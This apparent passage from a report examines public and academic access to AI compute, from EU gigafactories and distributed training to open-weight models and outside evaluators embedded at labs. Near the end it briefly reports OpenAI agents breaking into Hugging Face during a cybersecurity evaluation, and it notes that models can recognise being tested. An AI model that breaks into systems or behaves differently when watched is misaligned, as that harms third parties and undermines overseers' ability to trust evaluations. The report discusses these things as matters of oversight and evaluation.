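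The EU plans to build larger sites, which it calls "AI gigafactories". In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, four times as many as JUPITER. The Commission estimated that each site would cost €3 billion to €5 billion. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest.

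Private investors are to provide most of the money for the EU's gigafactories. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the host countries would contribute at least as much. If public bodies paid 34% and received the same share of computing time on 100,000 Blackwell chips, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take them about a year. Companies would control the remaining time and sell it to their customers.

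Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller. It consists mainly of Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Dawn, at Cambridge. Dawn opened with just over 1,000 Intel chips. The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, and in January 2025 it promised to expand the resource's capacity 20-fold by 2030.

Most British allocations are tiny by comparison with a record run. The entry-level route offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months. At 40% utilisation, that buys:

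10,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than Nvidia used for Megatron-BERT in 2019. It is enough to adapt or examine an existing model, which is what most applicants need. Other routes offer more. But a 20-fold expansion by 2030 is about 1.8-fold a year, and the record for training compute has rarely grown that slowly.

### China

State and private computing are harder to separate in China. The industry ministry reported 788 × 10^18 FLOP per second of AI computing capacity in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. That equals about 800,000 H100s, nearly three times as many as GPT-6 Astra's run would need to finish in 100 days. But the figure covers the whole country, including the data centres of private firms such as Alibaba and state-owned firms such as China Telecom.

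The central government decides where much of this capacity goes. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan of 2022 named eight national hubs, several of them in inland provinces with cheap electricity. City governments have built their own data centres, and some give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing time. These policies subsidise many users rather than one large run.

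Individual state laboratories have far less computing power. The cluster at Peng Cheng Laboratory, Baidu's partner on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, opened with 4,096 Huawei chips and a top speed of about 10^18 FLOP per second. It would need about 70 years to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. The laboratory has planned a successor 16 times as fast, which would need more than four years.

State-owned companies are slightly closer to the frontier than state laboratories. Epoch AI puts China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B, from September 2024, at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 14% of the record at the time. That is slightly more compute than the original Apertus run used, but the model counts as industry.

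### Training across many sites

If no public machine is large enough, several could in principle share a run, but the difficulty is communicating between them. In ordinary training, chips process different pieces of data, then combine their corrections to the parameters after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters and two bytes per correction, each chip would send 20 gigabytes per step. This would take 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second, while a step may take only a few seconds.

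In 2023, DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a training method that lets sites communicate much less often. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for several hundred steps. The sites then send only the total change in each parameter, average those changes, and continue from the combined model. With eight sites training a small language model, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

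Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of the method for INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. It trained 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That was about 0.1% of the record. The largest run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, which the Templar project trained in 2025 and 2026 with contributors who joined over the internet. With 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, it took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, again about 0.1% of the record when the team published it. Training runs over the internet had grown eightfold in 16 months but were no larger relative to the record.

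Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from an open-weight model by Zhipu AI. Better methods of distributed training will not necessarily favour outsiders, because big companies can also split their runs across data centres. Google did so for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, using fast private links between the sites.

Nor do they create more chips. Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER have about 40,000 between them. If they worked together with no loss at all, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would still take:

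9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (40,200 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 5.9 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.9 years

Their three sets of users would have to give up all other work in the meantime. Distributed training is more useful for runs of Apertus's size, because a university group could combine modest allocations from several centres when no single centre would give it a larger one.

### Should the public pay for a frontier-scale run?

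Proposals for a large public AI project often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory. In March 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open training data, petitioned governments for an international facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It wanted the facility to train open models, so that researchers anywhere could study their safety without a company's permission. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed plan for a European "CERN for AI" and estimated that the first three years would cost €30 billion to €35 billion.

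Others care more about who controls the technology. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for a "public option" in AI, a model that is accountable to voters instead of shareholders and competes with commercial ones. Xu and colleagues make a related case for Apertus, describing language models as infrastructure and public, open models as the alternative to depending on a few providers. They also want research institutions to build models so that those institutions have the expertise to teach the next generation of engineers.

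None of these aims strictly requires a record-setting run. Apertus already provides open data, open code and trained engineers with less than 1% of the record compute. LAION's argument depends more on scale than the others do, because an open model can reveal the dangers of frontier systems only if it behaves like them.

Cost is the most obvious objection. GPT-6 Astra's final run cost an estimated $920 million, and adding the cost of experiments would bring the total to between $1.1 billion and $3.7 billion, based on Cottier and colleagues' ratios. A government can afford this once, but if the record kept growing at its recent rate, it would be nearly five times as high after three years. Supporters can reply that the staff and the machine would remain useful afterwards.

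The money could also achieve more if spent on smaller models. By Ai2's accounting, $920 million would pay for more than 300 projects the size of Olmo 3. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, argues that such countries should not aim for the frontier. It budgets for 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead, about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. That model took roughly a tenth of GPT-4's compute but scored within about ten percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a combined measure of quality. The study adds that such models can run on limited hardware and that public bodies can audit them.

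In a 2021 response to the plans for NAIRR, the research institutes AI Now and Data & Society argued that if the government rents its computing from large cloud companies, public money will strengthen the firms it is meant to counterbalance. Falcon-180B is an example of such renting. Apertus was trained on a machine run by a public centre, though the centre still bought the chips from Nvidia. The partnerships behind Solstice and the gigafactories fall between these two cases.

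A public run could also make AI more dangerous by adding another developer to the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and found that extra teams can raise the risk of disaster. Releasing the model's weights openly would add another risk, since anyone could then remove its safeguards.

Some advocates of public control accept this argument and propose replacing private projects with a public one. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards became head of the British government's AI taskforce, described an "island", a secure facility where governments would conduct the riskiest research while forbidding companies to do it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a similar multinational body the same year. Whether a public run adds to the race therefore depends on whether governments restrict companies at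 the same time. The programmes in America, Europe and Britain treat companies as partners and do not restrict them.

A smaller public run would avoid some of these problems. One hundred days on all of JUPITER would take about 58 million chip-hours, worth $115 million at $2 an hour, and would keep other scientists off the machine for more than a quarter of the year. It could produce a model trained with about ten times as much compute as Apertus. That model would be well behind the frontier, so it would add little to the race, but it would be far larger than any model that outside researchers can now examine from its training data onwards.

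## Which research is out of reach without a frontier lab's compute?

Most AI research doesn't involve training a record-sized model. Some requires many smaller training runs, some requires access to the internals of a finished frontier model, and some requires only the model's answers. Whether a university can do a project without a frontier lab's compute depends on which of these the project requires.

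### What different questions require

The research behind GPT-3, for example, needed a record-sized training run because OpenAI had to train a much larger language model to find out what it would learn from its prompt. A similar experiment today would need a run larger than GPT-6 Astra's, which would itself take more than three years on all of JUPITER, the German public supercomputer.

Other questions need many mid-sized runs. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance between model size and training data for a given amount of compute. It concluded that the two should grow in proportion, and that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts these experiments at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. On H100s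 at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour:

1.05 × 10^23 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 74,000 chip-hours ≈ $150,000

A well-funded university group could now pay for the experiments that produced this result. But DeepMind also trained a full-sized model, Chinchilla, to confirm it. Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times the compute used for those experiments.

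Studying how a model works internally requires its parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained a separate network to break the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million patterns, many of which matched recognisable concepts. One pattern responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this without its permission, however much compute they had, because Anthropic doesn't release its models' parameters.

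Some research needs only a model's outputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours and close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The main expenses are designing the tasks and using the model.

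### How much compute new techniques take

Barnett's study measured how much compute researchers had used to develop techniques that labs use. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, and wanted to know whether limits on compute would also slow the invention of better methods. The same figures are evidence of how much people with little compute can invent.

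Barnett listed 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models with detailed technical papers. For each technique, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained for the paper that introduced it, including trial versions with one feature removed. Barnett also recorded the combined top speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough detail. The table shows eight of the techniques, with hardware speed given as the equivalent number of H100s.

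| Technique | Purpose | Developer | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | University of Edinburgh | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | Google | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Adjusts parameters during training | University of Freiburg | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among chips | Microsoft | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
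| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention | Stanford, University at Buffalo | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size and data | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | Meta | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Multi-head latent attention | Reduces memory use when generating text | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not given |

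Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible amount of compute. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their developers didn't need to train a whole model to check that it still worked. But they often needed a large cluster for a short time. Microsoft's tests of ZeRO used hardware as fast as 400 V100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. About half needed no more total compute than GPT-2's training run, which took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. A separate limit on hardware speed, set at that of eight H100s, would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

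The two halves are not identical, though. By a count of Barnett's table, only 11 to 14 of the 36 techniques fit under both limits, depending on a few borderline or missing figures. Eight H100s would match GPT-2's total compute in about a week, so a group that had them could exceed the compute limit by running them longer. The hardware result is less certain than the compute result because 13 techniques have no hardware figure, and ten of those took more than 10^22 FLOP.

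The techniques that needed little compute are also mostly older. Eight of the 36 date from 2024. All eight took more compute than training GPT-2, and seven took more than 30 times as much. Meta's experiments on multi-token prediction used more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Excluding techniques that needed negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a typical technique roughly doubled annually. If this growth continued, the median technique in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, or $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is a large sum for a professor but not for a frontier lab.

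Barnett's totals cover only reported experiments. They exclude failed ideas and most of the later work needed to show that a technique still helps in larger models. For example, OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP researching a way to train models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek later used another 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP checking it. But researchers with less compute might have managed with fewer or smaller experiments.

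The study also leaves out post-training and anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has kept secret. If the most valuable techniques of recent years came from large unpublished experiments, the list would understate how much compute it takes to invent new techniques.

### What universities have contributed

Universities developed seven of Barnett's 36 techniques, six of them using no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. FlashAttention is probably the best example of a small academic project that changed how companies train their models.

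In attention, a network compares each token with the others, so 10,000 tokens can require up to 100 million scores each time. Earlier software wrote these scores to the chip's main memory and then read them back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the small, much faster memory next to the chip's processing units. It keeps running totals to combine the blocks into the same answer as the earlier software.

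FlashAttention made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used alternative. Because it gives the same result as standard attention, no huge run was needed to show that quality hadn't suffered. Eight A100s could have done the reported experiments in about a week at 40% utilisation. Meta later used the technique for Llama 3.

Universities contribute to post-training. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a separate model to score them. Meta used it for Llama 3.

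Lack of compute can't fully explain why universities developed so few of the techniques, since companies also developed 14 of the 20 that clearly fit within GPT-2's compute. Companies had hired many of the researchers by then. Barnett's list may also favour companies because developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 techniques it lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

Better techniques can greatly reduce the compute needed for a good model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. But DeepSeek developed its techniques partly through its own mid-sized experiments. Its work on multi-head latent attention took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of what it later used for DeepSeek-V3. Those experiments would have taken a year and a half on eight H100s.

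### Studying models that companies release

Open-weight models let outsiders do much of the research that would otherwise require a lab's permission. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine their activations, retrain them, or repeat another group's test on exactly the same model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

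How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so estimates based on them may be too short. These estimates also leave out closed models that labs use internally but haven't released.

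On the index that Raschka used, *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag shrinking from nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

A lag of this size hardly matters for many questions. Someone studying how language models store facts, for example, can learn a lot from a model that is six months old. A small group can also build on work it could never have afforded. In January 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned an Alibaba model on 1,000 worked problems in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. But Alibaba had paid for the original training, and one of Google's models had generated the worked solutions.

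Even running the best open-weight models can strain a university's equipment. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes 13 of them, or seven at half a byte per parameter. Most academics in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had one to eight GPUs, usually less powerful than an H100.

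Nearly all the leading open-weight models come from companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon. These companies usually withhold the training data, so outsiders can observe a model's behavior but often can't trace it to the data that produced it. Apertus and Olmo 3 come with their training data, but their training runs were far smaller.

Companies also influence what outsiders study by deciding which models to release. Google's decision to publish BERT, for example, made useful outside research possible. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or experimented with BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

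Open-weight models may fall behind where compute isn't the main requirement. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their own users. A university can't get this kind of feedback by renting chips, because it comes from millions of people using a model every day.

### The retreat from compute-heavy topics

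Academic-only teams retreated from topics that rely on compute, particularly in language research. Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 2.76% fall in these teams' share of papers on language modelling and a 2.18% fall in their share on machine translation, compared with a 1.73% fall across the largest areas of machine learning.

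Academics also wrote about compute less than companies did. Between 2012 and 2021, use of compute-related words rose 33.0% in industry abstracts and 17.8% in academic ones. Leading industry papers on language often dealt with engineering problems such as unstable training or splitting a model across chips, while leading academic papers rarely did.

People outside industry produced a shrinking share of the published knowledge about how to train large models. Academics did not necessarily write fewer papers on these topics, since companies may have written more.

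Less of that knowledge may reach the public when companies produce it. From a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, Besiroglu and colleagues picked out the 94 that introduced new models, and found published code for 69 of them. They then estimated how the odds of release changed with the share of authors from industry, allowing for the year and the number of authors. All-academic teams published their code 81.4% of the time, and the odds for all-industry teams were 0.219 times as high:

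0.814 ÷ 0.186 × 0.219 ≈ 0.96

0.96 ÷ (1 + 0.96) ≈ 49%

The 49% is a statistical model's prediction, not a direct count of all-industry papers. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 94 papers. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 80%, assuming the academic figure is exact. Industry teams therefore probably released code less often, but the gap could have been small or very large.

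The sample ends in 2021, and Stanford HAI's count for 2025 shows that developers now withhold the code for most notable models.

### Findings that appear only at scale

Some results don't appear in small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved quickly. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems only above about 10^23 FLOP, so a researcher who had tested the idea on a small model would probably have given it up.

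Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the models are scored. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn any credit, steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden leap. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about 3% of the time, assuming independent errors. At 90% per digit, it will succeed about 59% of the time. With partial credit, GPT-3's progress on arithmetic looked much smoother.

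Their argument suggests that groups with little compute may be able to predict an ability by testing smaller models with a finer measure. Part of the argument itself relied only on GPT-3's outputs. But a smooth trend in a score doesn't show what people will be able to do with a larger model, or what new risks it will bring.

The cost of observing a given effect falls over time. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a university could now reproduce the jump in arithmetic, years after OpenAI first could. Effects that appear only in the newest models remain out of reach until someone releases a comparable model or trains one more cheaply.

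Labs also use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise during this internal use, when outsiders have nothing to test. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development than when outside testers usually receive a model.

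### AI agents as research labour

A lab can also turn its chips into research staff by running AI agents, which write code and carry out experiments with limited supervision. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, running on an H100 at 10% utilisation:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 100 billion) ≈ 500 tokens per second

If each agent generates 50 tokens per second, one chip can support about ten agents. A university group with eight H100s could then run 80 at a time. Anthropic could run about 120,000 on 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. The real numbers would depend on the size of the model and the length of the documents it reads, but Anthropic's advantage would be similar.

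Anthropic already relies heavily on such agents. In September 2026 the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Including other developers' models in the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

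METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. A lab's advantage can therefore grow even if its training runs don't grow any faster.

The 26% figure is too small to explain a doubling by itself. If Anthropic's staff did as much as before and Claude's share came on top, the total would rise by a factor of:

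1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude would also have to speed up the work that people still lead, unless other causes mattered more than METR thinks. Benchmark progress may also not rise in proportion to the work done. People remain a bottleneck too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is now limited by how fast its staff can review code.

Outsiders can rent many of the same agents, and universities might benefit more from them because they lack engineers who can keep a large run going. An agent could do some of that work for much less than an engineer's salary. Agents have also become good at reproducing published research. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and check the results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

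AI agents still need chips to run the experiments they design. Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If labour became that plentiful, compute would limit research more than it does now, and universities have far less compute than frontier labs. Labs can also use their best models before anyone else can buy access to them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

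Since 2026, some outsiders have been able to study frontier models inside the companies that make them. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes their access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in certain categories and decides what falls into them.

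Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders need the compute and training details to estimate the size of a training run.

Access to private lab reports has already changed what the public knows. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this version was less definite and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but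 says those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The evidence for this was in Anthropic's internal records, so more compute would not have helped METR find it. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

The public still couldn't check the result. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, and that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

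In November 2026, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed set of questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

### Can access replace ownership?

For questions about a particular company's model, access is more useful than compute. A university with a record-sized cluster could train a different model, but it wouldn't know how Anthropic's model behaves before release or whether OpenAI's monitoring works. Apollo points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Models can also recognise that someone is testing them, which makes their answers less reliable as evidence.

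In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that companies give academics controlled access to models they wouldn't release openly, and that independent auditors check developers' claims. This would cost far less than a public frontier run and wouldn't add another competitor. Scientists in other fields also share equipment they don't own, as physicists do at CERN.

Unlike physicists at CERN, outside researchers who study frontier models depend on the companies that sell them. An AI company can choose its evaluators, limit their questions and withhold their evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can judge it for themselves. Cotra, who works with METR, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but thinks expert judgement alone is a poor basis for safety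 standards.

Even a company's own staff can find it hard to be independent. Besiroglu and colleagues cite the case of a Google researcher who reportedly lost her job over a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, although Google said she had resigned. A tenured professor has more freedom to publish such a paper, but an outside evaluator who needs the company's permission to return may not have that freedom.

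Access to a finished model also isn't enough to run the experiments that would best explain it. To find out whether certain training data caused a behaviour, a researcher would ideally retrain the model without those data, which at GPT-6 Astra's size would cost about another $920 million. Even the labs can rarely afford such comparisons at full scale, so they use smaller models, and outsiders with a few hundred or a few thousand chips can do the same. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face adds that repeating another group's test may require the model's weights, which evaluators at one company can't share with everyone else.

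Outsiders therefore need both access to the companies' models and a moderate amount of their own compute. A cluster like the one Ai2 used for Olmo 3 would support many of the controlled experiments that can't be done through access alone, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a record run. Access would be more dependable if companies couldn't withdraw it. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to suggest ways for governments to help fund outside evaluators and protect their access and independence.
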